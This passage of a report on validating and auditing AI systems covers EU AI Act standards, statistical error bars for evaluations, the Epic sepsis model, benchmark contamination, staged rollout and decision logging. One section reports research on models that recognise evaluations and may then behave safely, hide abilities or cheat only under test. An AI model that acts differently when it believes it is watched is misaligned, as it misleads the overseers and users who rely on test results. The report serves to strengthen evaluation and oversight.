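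The final EU AI Act kept the disputed wording in Article 10, which requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Article 9 partly addresses the criticism by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. But it doesn't set the thresholds or explain how to choose the test cases.

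Technical standards are supposed to provide such details, but most are still unfinished. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on subjects including accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*.

CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard, *prEN 18286* (October 2025), requires test plans to include numerical limits "or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result. This would stop a provider from choosing the pass mark after the test. Providers must also describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce the test. But the clause does not mention random sampling, so a provider could apply a strict limit to a badly chosen sample.

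The draft refers readers to another standard, prEN 18229-2, for accuracy testing. This second part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* was going to cover accuracy and robustness when DIN, the German standards body, began work on its version in May 2025. By July 2026 the second part was about transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. On 4 August 2026, DIN began separate projects on accuracy (now the fourth part) and robustness. The committee can presumably reuse its earlier work, but these projects started only 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

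Other drafts deal with parts of a valid test:

| Draft | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, May 2026 | The provider sets objective criteria for acceptable risk | The acceptable level |
| Computer vision, March 2026 | Test data "should" be statistically representative of real conditions | "Should" marks a recommendation in a standard |
| Robustness of neural networks, December 2025 | The developer sets thresholds early and justifies them | Test data need to be independent of training data only as far as is reasonably practical |

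CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) would allow one provider to accept 20 missed cases in 100 and another to accept 40, provided that each had followed the process for setting its criteria. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* warns that its metrics are measurements at one point in time and do not guarantee stable performance everywhere. An international draft from ISO/IEC (2025) has weaker wording on independence than the rule Nessler and colleagues propose, under which any leak of information invalidates the test.

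Another European draft, on datasets, may make "sufficiently representative" easier to check. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is, and covers both training and test data. Such metrics can compare a sample with the population on listed characteristics, such as age and sex. Random sampling tends to match the population on unlisted characteristics too, so the metrics are useful for checking a random sample but are a poor replacement for one.

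### Error bars for language models

Nessler and colleagues think their method can also work for chatbots, within limits. A tester can sample typical first questions from users and measure how often the chatbot answers correctly. But results from randomly chosen questions do not predict how often a user who keeps rephrasing a request will get a forbidden answer, because that user is searching for a failure.

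Even for ordinary questions, the calculation needs some changes. Suppose the sepsis tool uses a language model to decide whether a doctor's note mentions a suspected infection, and the hospital tests it on 100 notes. The model may give different answers to the same note on different runs. Say that it is always right on 50 notes, right half the time on 40, and always wrong on 10, so that its average score is 70%. The hospital can run each note K times and average the results. The score's variance, the square of its standard error, is then

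(variance between notes + average variance within a note / K) / number of notes = (0.11 + 0.10/K) / 100

More runs reduce only the second term. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark stands for. The first has only the variance within notes, and the second has both. This makes a large difference to the margin of error, which is 1.96 standard errors:

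| Runs of each note | Margin for these 100 notes | Margin for all such notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.2 points | ±9.0 points |
| 10 | ±2.0 points | ±6.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±6.5 points |

The hospital cares about future notes, so it needs the last column, where ten runs help a little and a thousand would add almost nothing more. Collecting more notes would work better. Treating the 1,000 answers from ten runs as 1,000 separate notes would give a margin of ±2.8 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

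Questions can also come in clusters. If the hospital asks five questions about each of 40 notes, it has 200 answers, but a confusing note may cause several mistakes at once. When every cluster has m questions and the correlation between answers in the same cluster is r, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the factor is 3. The margin for a score of 80% rises from ±5.5 points to ±9.6, as if the hospital had asked only 67 unrelated questions. Evan Miller of Anthropic reported in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that allowing for clusters could make the standard error on popular benchmarks more than three times as large.

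Small benchmarks need particular care. Many testers use a simple formula that takes the observed score and adds or subtracts 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score)/n). If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, this gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the usual formulas make error bars much too narrow on small benchmarks, and they recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result that justifies the simple formula for large samples.)

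A further source of error is the grader. Many questions have no single correct wording, so testers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Suppose that this judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is really right 80% of the time will then score 0.9 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, and one that is right 60% of the time will score 62%. The judge has shrunk a difference of 20 points to 14. If the tester knows the judge's error rates, it is possible to work backwards:

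true score = (observed score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the first model, this gives (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80. People have to estimate the judge's error rates by grading a sample of answers, which adds uncertainty. If the judge accepted 10 of 50 answers that people considered wrong, its true rate of accepting wrong answers could be anywhere from 11% to 33%. This alone would put the model's true score between about 75% and 82%, however many questions it had answered. The error rates may also differ between models, for instance if the judge is biased toward one model's style. Young's study of written reasoning showed that changing the judge can move a result by much more than most error bars would suggest.

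A benchmark score should come with the number of questions, runs and clusters of related questions, how its confidence interval was calculated, and how closely the grader agrees with human graders. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a system that scores 82% is better than one that scores 79%.

### Proving a property for every input

A test gives statistical evidence about a population, and the system may always fail on an untested input. For some properties, engineers can instead use formal verification to prove that a model has the property for every input in a given range. According to Ashmore and colleagues, when a property does not hold, the tools typically provide a counterexample, an input that violates it, which developers can use to improve the model.

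One of the simplest methods computes interval bounds. Take a tiny neural network with one input, x, and the output

y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. An engineer wants to prove that y is positive whenever x is between 0 and 0.5. The calculation follows the whole range of inputs through the network:

| Step | x from 0 to 0.5 | x from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| relu(x + 1) | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
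| relu(x) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 2 |
| Lowest possible y | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Highest possible y | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

In the first range y is at least 0.5, so the engineer has proved that it is positive for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. In the second range the bounds are −1 and 3, which don't show whether y is positive. But y is 1 whenever x is 0 or more, because relu(x + 1) is then x + 1 and relu(x) is x. The bounds are too wide because the method ignores that x has the same value in both terms. To get −1, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second.

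The engineer can complete the proof by dividing the range into smaller intervals. For an interval of width w, the bounds on y are 1 − w and 1 + w, so any width below 1 is enough. Dividing the range from 0 to 2 into three equal parts gives a lower bound of 1/3 in each, which proves that y is positive throughout. This soon becomes impractical for larger networks. If the sepsis tool used 20 readings and the engineer had to divide each into three parts, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations to check. Better methods track how the terms depend on the same input and divide the range only where necessary.

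Researchers compare such methods in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Its 2025 problems included small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with six layers of 50 artificial neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many. A typical problem covers only a limited range of inputs, such as small changes to one image, so a proof for VGG-16 would not establish that it recognises objects correctly in general.

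Whether a claim can be proved depends as much on the kind of property as on the size of the network. Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks* that current tools can only verify how outputs vary when inputs change. For the sepsis tool, an engineer might prove that no change of up to two beats a minute in a certain patient's pulse would switch off the alert, which would reassure a nurse worried about small measurement errors. Nobody could prove in the same way that the tool catches 80% of sepsis cases, because that depends on which patients fall ill, and there is no formula for sepsis to compare the tool with.

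A proof may also stop applying when the software moves to different hardware. According to ISO/IEC's draft, adapting a neural network to particular hardware can change its numerical precision and so affect its robustness. The provider would need to check that a result about the model in its laboratory still holds for the version on the hospital's computers.

Formal proof has gone much further for ordinary software. Engineers have proved that seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system), behaves as its specification requires, though the work took about 20 person-years. A computer can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust its author's reasoning, but people still need to check that it proves the property they want.

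Such proofs cover hand-written code, not the behaviour of a trained model. They could still help the hospital, because much of the sepsis tool is ordinary software. The provider might prove that the program passing alerts to the nurses' screens never discards one while it is running. The hospital would still need its 400 cases to find out whether the model raises alerts for the right patients.

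## Why a system can pass its tests and fail in use

Version 3.2 of the sepsis tool could pass its test on 400 cases and still fail on the wards. A test result applies to the patients, definitions and working conditions of the test, and any of these may differ in use. Tests of language models can also be unreliable because the model may have seen the questions during training or may detect that it is being tested. Good tests for the most capable models are also becoming hard to devise.

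### Different patients and different definitions

In 2018, the American health-record software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With alerts set to a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

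This alert rate is close to the 15% that the hypothetical provider promises, but the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

Epic had reported an "area under the curve", or AUC, of 76–83%. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 50%. The Michigan researchers measured 63%. Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict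 which cases doctors will recognise as sepsis, and when. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a different definition. Both figures could therefore be correct, but a hospital could use only the lower one to judge whether the alerts would give its doctors new information.

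In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC of 82–92% was in line with the 83–86% that Epic had reported. But the sites differed a great deal. For a fair comparison, the researchers chose a threshold at each site that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they included:

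| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score that catches 60% of included cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all cases caught, if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

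If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the included cases. The fourth row reflects Epic's advice to disregard scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Excluding them is fair when judging the model's calculations, but they had sepsis and got no usable warning. The last row, calculated from the others, is therefore closer to what a hospital would experience.

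Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops on a ward. Michigan and Oregon contributed data only from large specialist hospitals, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Staff in the study were also already seeing the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it is, but the effect was probably small because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

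*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem because the model was running silently at three hospitals near Boston. In 31,951 stays, the unadjusted second version caught 62% of cases at the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, with about six false alerts for every true one. It caught 67% of cases among patients over 69 but 35% among those under 34, although the younger group had only 54 cases.

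The AUC was 86% when the researchers counted each stay once. It fell to 62% when they checked every hour whether the score predicted the onset of sepsis within the next eight hours, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method gives a higher AUC because it takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began and ignores earlier false alerts for the same patient. Patients without sepsis also tend to have short stays, which leave less time for a false alert. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce interruptions for staff, lowered the AUC to 53%, probably because an early false alert could suppress a later true one.

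Tuttle and colleagues think both methods are useful. Counting admissions shows whether a patient ever gets a warning, while counting predictions is closer to what a nurse experiences. The hypothetical provider's claim counts admissions, so it permits alerts on 300 admissions a month but doesn't limit the number of alerts per admission. If each of those admissions set off three alerts, the nurses would have to deal with 900 a month.

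Before relying on a sepsis tool's alerts, a hospital can look for signs that the tool may perform differently there than at the provider's test sites. The share of patients with sepsis may differ, more cases may begin on the wards, or the tool's usual scores may be higher or lower. To find out how much these differences matter, the hospital can run the tool on its own patients without showing staff the alerts, using its own definition of sepsis and counting alerts as its nurses would receive them.

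### A model that was fair in testing

In 2021 Amsterdam began trying to build a system that could detect welfare fraud without treating any group unfairly. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, the city's Smart Check model used 15 pieces of information to flag applications that might need investigation, which an employee then examined. The city trained the model on past applications, so any bias in earlier decisions could influence it.

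Amsterdam tested its model for bias, found some and revised the model. According to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by a technology speaker, the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men even though none of the 15 criteria was a sensitive characteristic. The city then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. For example, if officials had once investigated migrants too readily, developers could give those cases less weight. The register entry for the pilot lists equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach and refers to an analysis of bias by age, country of birth and nationality, among other characteristics.

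After a pilot on live applications, the city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of their investigation, the city scrapped the system because some biases remained, including one against women. The blog post says the bias had shifted from being against migrants and men to being against Dutch nationals and women.

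An invented example shows how a bias can appear in a pilot after developers have removed it in testing. Suppose that a model wrongly flags 30% of honest applicants whose papers are incomplete and 5% of those whose papers are complete. In the old records, 20% of honest applicants of each sex have incomplete papers, so the model wrongly flags 10% of the men and 10% of the women:

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%

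If 40% of the honest women who apply during the pilot have incomplete papers, the model will wrongly flag 15% of honest women and still only 10% of honest men. The model hasn't changed and has never used anyone's sex, but the developers' balance between men and women depended on who was in the old records.

This failure shows up as a larger difference in wrongful flags between groups in the pilot than in the test. To measure this difference, a city needs to know which flags are wrong, so its investigators should examine flagged applications and a random sample of the others without being told which were flagged. The city can then compare the model's choices with those its caseworkers would have made.

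According to the register, the city would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam. That criterion was too vague to settle by measurement, but the city did stop. It also released several versions of the model, along with data from real applications, in response to a public records request, so outsiders could examine the failure. If the city had relied on its bias analysis and skipped the pilot, it might have introduced the system for everyone.

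### Questions the model has already seen

Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and this may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. A model that has memorised an answer can get the question right without the skill that the question should measure. Researchers call this contamination, and they have several ways to look for it, which *LeakScale* (2026) and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) survey:

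| Check | Sign of contamination | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text or the web for each question | Long stretches of identical wording | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Give the model part of a question and ask for the rest | It supplies the missing words exactly | A model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question |
| Measure how probable the model finds the wording | It finds even the unusual words likely | Needs access to the model's probabilities |
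| Compare the benchmark's published order with shuffled orders | The model finds the published order more probable | Works only if the training text kept that order |
| Reword the questions | The score drops | Rewording may make a question harder |

The check on question order is attractive because the tester can calculate the chance of a false alarm. If the model has never seen the benchmark, it is no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. A tester who compares the published order with 99 random orders therefore has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding it the most probable.

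*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* searches the web for questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It treats a question as contaminated if at least 30% of its eight-word sequences appear online with the correct answer. Researchers can then compare a model's scores on the contaminated and clean questions. For example, if a model correctly answers 180 of 200 contaminated questions and 560 of 800 clean ones, it scores 74% overall but 70% on the clean questions, so contamination seems to have added four points.

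That estimate could be wrong, because the questions that people copy most often may also be the easiest. *LeakScale* notes that early audits had trouble estimating how much an overlap in wording affected scores. A cleaner measurement would compare two models that differ only in whether they saw the questions. Researchers can also rewrite the whole test. When they rebuilt MMLU with strict controls against contamination, models' scores fell and their ranking changed, so the original test could mislead a buyer about both how good a model is and which model is better.

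*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination does the most damage to benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. Suppose every leading model can answer 960 of 1,000 questions, through skill or memory, so only the other 40 distinguish between models. A model that answers 20 of those 40 scores 98.0% overall and one that answers 28 scores 98.8%, so the two look almost equal.

As with the sepsis cases, a buyer can avoid the problem by testing on material newer than the model, such as recent doctors' notes that have never left the hospital.

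### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. During a test, it might follow safety rules because its behavior is likely to be checked, or break them because actions in a simulation seem to have no consequences. It might also hide an ability or look for a way to cheat. In all these cases, the test results misrepresent how the model will behave for users.

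In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, 89%, which means that given one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 76%. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

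The researchers regard these results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. But this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The results also depend on the method. Every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models. Using one fixed set of questions for all models could lower a model's result by up to eight points, more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

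Some models write, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on one kind of test. Anthropic reported that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that a model has not detected the test.

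The best evidence that this recognition affects results comes from experiments on models' internal activity. Researchers have found patterns in that activity which correspond to recognising a test. When they strengthened or removed those patterns, the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. The size of the effect on an ordinary evaluation is less clear, but it could be large. Suppose that a model recognises 80% of tests, behaves safely in 99% of those and in 90% of the others, and never mistakes real use for a test. Its test score would be

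0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 90% = 97.2%

In real use, the system would behave safely only 90% of the time, so unsafe behaviour would be more than three times as common as in the test.

Testers can measure how easily models recognise each test and report that beside the score, as Li and colleagues recommend. Most tests are currently easy to recognise. On a selection of the benchmarks in the study, three leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average. Developers can also suppress the internal patterns linked to recognising tests and see whether behaviour gets worse, but outsiders cannot do this without access to a model's inner workings.

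Another approach takes real conversations and has the model under test write a new last reply. Li and colleagues found that even replacing the last nine messages did not remove a conversation's original style. They advise using conversations from the same model family instead, although a developer may have none before a release.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard to score

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Measuring it requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. Few of the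 tasks were very long, and the human times for those were often guesses.

Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. The horizon has kept doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Using estimates affects the horizon itself more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed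 METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

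Other work is hard to score, whatever its length. Developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the result. Such training is harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the staff judged that none was good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are still few such tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how fast models are improving at them.

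An AI system can score high on benchmarks and still do disappointing work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A buyer can run a similar test on a small scale. If a hospital wants an AI system to write discharge letters, doctors can grade a sample of the system's letters mixed with letters by colleagues, without knowing who wrote which.

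### Releasing the system in stages

Some of these failures appear only with real patients, so the hospital should introduce the sepsis tool in a way that limits the harm if it fails. Its test on admissions from October to January can serve as the first stage, with the tool running silently beside current practice. If it passes, staff on two wards start to receive the alerts on 1 March 2027, and the other general wards follow in June. The hospital sets the conditions for stopping before the first stage begins:

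| Stage | What it can show | When the hospital stops |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, October to January, about 8,000 admissions and 400 sepsis cases | Whether the tool flags the right patients here | The tool catches fewer than 336 of the 400 cases, or flags more than 1,137 admissions |
| Pilot on two wards, March to May | What staff do with the alerts | Staff examine fewer than 80% of flagged patients within 30 minutes, or nurses skip their usual checks because there was no alert |
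| Full use, from June | Whether the results last, and hold on every ward | The tool catches fewer than 70 of 100 cases in any month, or the provider changes the model without a new test |

The limits for silent running ensure that the whole confidence interval meets the claim. The limit of 1,137 admissions, or 14.2% of 8,000, is slightly below the promised 15% to allow for chance.

A drawback of silent running is that a good tool will identify some patients whom nobody treats early, and a doctor might object to ignoring those warnings. The hospital can answer that these patients still get the usual care and that it does not yet know whether the warnings are any better than those of the first Epic model. This argument is weaker once staff depend on a tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both Epic versions silently, because the hospitals needed one of them for patient care. They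 kept the old version running silently after the new one took over, so they could still compare the two.

If the two wards take a tenth of the hospital's admissions, the pilot will include about 30 sepsis cases in three months, too few to check the 80% claim again. But it will include about 90 admissions with an alert, enough to show whether staff respond to most of them. If a nurse skips a check because the tool gave no alert, that is reason enough to stop the pilot, because the hospital's safety argument depends on nurses continuing to check every patient.

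If the hospital has to stop the alerts, it can return the tool to silent running, find the cause and start again from the first stage. Staff need to be able to work without the alerts at an hour's notice, so managers should not reduce the number of nurses based on the pilot.

The same stages suit a chatbot. A developer can run the new model on copies of real requests and have experts grade the answers without sending them to users. This has an added advantage for chatbots, because real requests contain fewer clues that a test is under way. An agent that sends email or moves money is harder to test silently, because it has to act on something. The developer can build a copy of the email system, but the agent may detect the test because the people in the copy never reply.

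## Keeping records so that a past decision can be checked

Suppose the sepsis tool gives no alert for a patient one night in July 2027, doctors find sepsis the next morning, and the family complains in February 2028. By then the provider may have retrained the model, the hospital may have changed the alert threshold, and someone may have corrected the chart. Running the current tool on the current chart would only show what the tool does now, so the hospital needs records from July to find out what happened that night.

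### What to keep

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record called MedLog, which software would create every time a medical AI model runs. Its nine fields cover the time and identifiers, the model, who or what called it, the patient, the inputs, intermediate results, outputs, later outcomes and users' feedback. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, wants financial firms to keep a similar bundle for AI agents, including the model itself where they can get it. For the sepsis tool, which uses one model to read doctors' notes and another to calculate a score, the two proposals together would require roughly this:

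| Record | In the sepsis example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each reading, and when it reached the tool | The tool seems to have ignored a blood test that arrived late |
| Model version | Version 3.2, and the exact release of the language model | Someone reruns a newer model and gets a different score |
| Settings | The alert threshold, and any setting that controls randomness | Nobody knows whether a score of 0.58 should have set off an alert |
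| Instructions | The text that tells the language model what to look for | A reworded sentence changes what counts as a suspected infection |
| Responses from other software | The results that the laboratory's computer sent | The laboratory has since corrected them |
| Hand-offs | The summary that the language model passed to the scoring model | Nobody can tell which model lost the crucial fact |
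| Output | Every score, and what appeared on the nurse's screen | A log of alerts contains nothing about a patient who had none |
| Human action | Who saw the output, what they did and why | Nobody can separate the tool's mistakes from the staff's |

A log needs the time of each input, because a model's predictions can get worse as its inputs age. Noori and colleagues used MedLog to follow BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in a Swiss intensive care unit. Among patients who got worse within eight hours, the predicted risk fell as the age of their last laboratory test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. Staff at the bedside could not see this fault, and it would not have been visible in a log without times.

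*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that the organisation chart some organisations rely on is not evidence of human oversight. It says they should name a reviewer, specify that person's authority, what prompts them to intervene and whom they turn to next, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

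MedLog's software sends its first message when the model starts, so a record exists even if there is a crash. Later messages add the output and, perhaps weeks afterwards, the outcome. When several agents work on one case, a shared identifier links their records.

### Privacy and cost

The Swiss trial produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or more than 1,000 per patient. If the sepsis tool scores each patient every 15 minutes during a five-day stay, the hospital's 2,000 monthly admissions will produce 960,000 records a month. At 5 kilobytes each, these records take up less than 5 gigabytes and cost very little to store. Scans and long texts need far more space. Noori and colleagues suggest storing a reference to such inputs instead of a copy, though this works only if the hospital keeps the original unchanged.

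Privacy is the harder problem. The log is a second copy of sensitive medical information, and it also shows how quickly each nurse responded, which managers might want to use for other purposes. Noori and colleagues propose recording only a sample of some details and deleting records after a set time. Sampling works well for estimating how often the tool fails but poorly for preparing for disputes, because if the hospital keeps one score in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it won't have the one the family asks about.

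A reasonable compromise is to keep a compact record of every score, and full details for alerts, scores just below the threshold and a random sample of the rest. The hospital could delete the full details once the time for complaints has passed. It would usually have only the compact record for a patient whose score was far below the threshold, so that record should at least include the readings.

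### Why the same input can give different outputs

With complete records, the hospital can rerun version 3.2 to try to reproduce July's output. This usually works for a small frozen model but is less certain for the language model that reads the notes. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether a server processes it alone or with other requests, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains.

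The cause is rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. If it keeps three digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

because each 0.4 disappears when the computer adds it to 100 separately. Servers group requests into batches to save time, and the order of additions depends on the size of the batch, according to *LLM-42* (2026). The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and all the text after that point may diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes.

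In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that outputs for the same input vary mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes how many requests are processed together in a batch. It disputed the earlier common explanation that a chip runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. On the company's account, the hospital's result may depend on how many other people were using the same server that night, which the hospital has no way to record.

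*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes several remedies that people often confuse. Fixing the seed, the number that starts a sequence of random choices, repeats those choices but does not prevent rounding differences. Deterministic calculations give the same result for the same batch. Only batch-invariant serving gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Storing numbers with more digits makes differences rarer, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cautions that it does not guarantee identical results. Another option is to calculate with whole numbers, which give the same total in whatever order they are added, as long as they stay within the computer's range.

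If the supplier offers none of these, the hospital can run the note through the model 100 times and count how often it overlooks the infection. That would show how likely July's output was, but the hospital would need the log to know what the model produced.

### The verifiability gap

Han studies what happens when an organisation delegates decisions to AI agents and has to justify one of them later. A bank's agent might refuse a loan today, for example, and an examiner might ask for the reasons in six months. Han calls the shortfall in evidence the "verifiability gap":

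gap = verification required − verification available, or zero if enough is available

The more authority an AI agent has, the more evidence is needed to check its decisions. An agent that refuses loans needs more evidence behind it than one that summarises applications for a human lender, even if both use the same model. The evidence needed also depends on who is checking the decision, what standard of proof they apply and how much time has passed. It can be used to explain the decision faithfully, reproduce it, or both. The evidence for a single decision can be insufficient even if the system is accurate and fair overall.

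Han also expresses the gap in bits. If a refusal could have come about in eight materially different ways, all equally likely, an auditor needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify the right one. If the bank kept only the answer to one yes-or-no question about the process, it has at most 1 bit, and the gap is at least 2 bits. Han acknowledges that an auditor may still fail when the gap is zero, because the bank could have stored many bits that have nothing to do with the decision. The measure shows why long chains of agents need more records. Each agent that summarises another's work may drop a detail, such as part of an applicant's income, and no later agent can recover it.

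A bank can close the gap by giving the agent less authority, by keeping records of hand-offs and other intermediate steps, or by preserving the model so that the bank can rerun the decision. Preserving the model may be impossible when a supplier hosts it.

"Reproducible" can mean several things here, and Han measures them separately:

| Kind of reproducibility | Question |
|---|---|
| Current outcome | Does today's system reach the same verdict every time? |
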